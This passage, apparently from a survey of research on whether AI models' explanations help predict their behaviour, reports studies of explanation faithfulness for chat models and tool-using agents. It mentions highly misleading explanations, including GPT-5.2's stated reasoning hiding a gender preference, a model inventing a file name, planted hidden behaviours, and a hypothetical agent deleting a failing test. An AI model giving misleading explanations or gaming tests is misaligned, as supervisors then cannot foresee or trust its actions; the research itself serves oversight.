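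In one example, a chain of thought mentioned that the passage contained nothing about an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the next question asked when that office was founded. The judge had predicted a date, but after reading the explanation it correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. It could have got the same information by reading the passage more carefully. In the tests by Poché and colleagues, simulators scored well by using prior knowledge of the task. Here the explanation supplied information about the task, and the no-explanation baseline can't separate that from information about the model.

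### Newer models

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took real cases from datasets, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, and paired each with another case that differed in at most two features. Using these pairs instead of asking a language model to invent follow-up questions keeps the follow-ups realistic and limits how much outside knowledge a prediction needs.

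Five language models predicted the answers with and without explanations. Because a high baseline leaves little room for improvement, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 72% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.07 / 0.28 = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. By this measure, explanations from the 18 models removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family wrote more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size.

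Mayne and colleagues also used the test to count highly misleading explanations, meaning those that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. These occurred in about 6% to 15% of cases. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Nobody could have inferred this preference from the explanation.

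A model's own explanations were also more useful for predicting its answers than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that the same general tendencies shape both a model's explanation and its next answer. The explanation would then help predict the next answer even if the model had no access to what caused the first.

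All the predictors were language models, so these results don't measure how much people would gain. In Hong and Roth's comparison, model judges gained much more than people did, so people may gain less here too.

Each model also answered each question only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to such tests because a language model may give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input again. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a follow-up question in 70% of runs. A reader who understood it perfectly would predict "yes" and be wrong 30% of the time, and those errors would count against the explanation.

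### Models that use tools

A language model that searches files, runs code or sends messages is fully an agent, because each action changes the situation it faces next. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) takes a partial step towards testing explanations of such agents. Its program looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to realistic prompts, edits the prompt, and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. Because the program measures how often the behaviour occurs instead of relying on a single answer, it largely avoids the problem of varying outputs.

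In one case, Gemma 3 wrongly described the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the program renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. In another case, a model invented a file name when it called a tool. The program traced this to an instruction to reply with no other text, because without that instruction the model pointed out that the file was missing.

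Karvonen and colleagues then gave another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs, it could also use one of three tools that translate the first model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions over the transcript alone, although the same kinds of tool had helped uncover hidden behaviour that researchers had planted in models. The tools' output usually referred to both the edited detail and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. The output of the tool that writes free descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that affected the behaviour.

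No people took part. Only about 9% of the main set of prompts came from agent transcripts, so the result mostly concerns ordinary conversations. The predictor had to judge whether an edit would change a behaviour, rather than predict an agent's next action.

A next-action test would apply the general score from the studies of game-playing agents. The predictor would see everything the agent had done so far, with or without an explanation, and choose the next tool call from a list. The choice of steps to test would matter as much as it did for the delivery robot. Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps, of which 80 are routine, such as running the tests after changing the code. Without an explanation, a predictor gets 78 of the routine steps and 5 of the other 20 right. With an explanation of how the agent deals with failed tests, it gets 12 of those 20 right and the same number of routine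 steps. Overall accuracy rises by 7 points, from 83% to 90%, but accuracy on the 20 non-routine steps rises by 35 points. Those 20 would include the steps a supervisor most needs to foresee, such as the agent's choice between fixing the code and deleting the test that failed.
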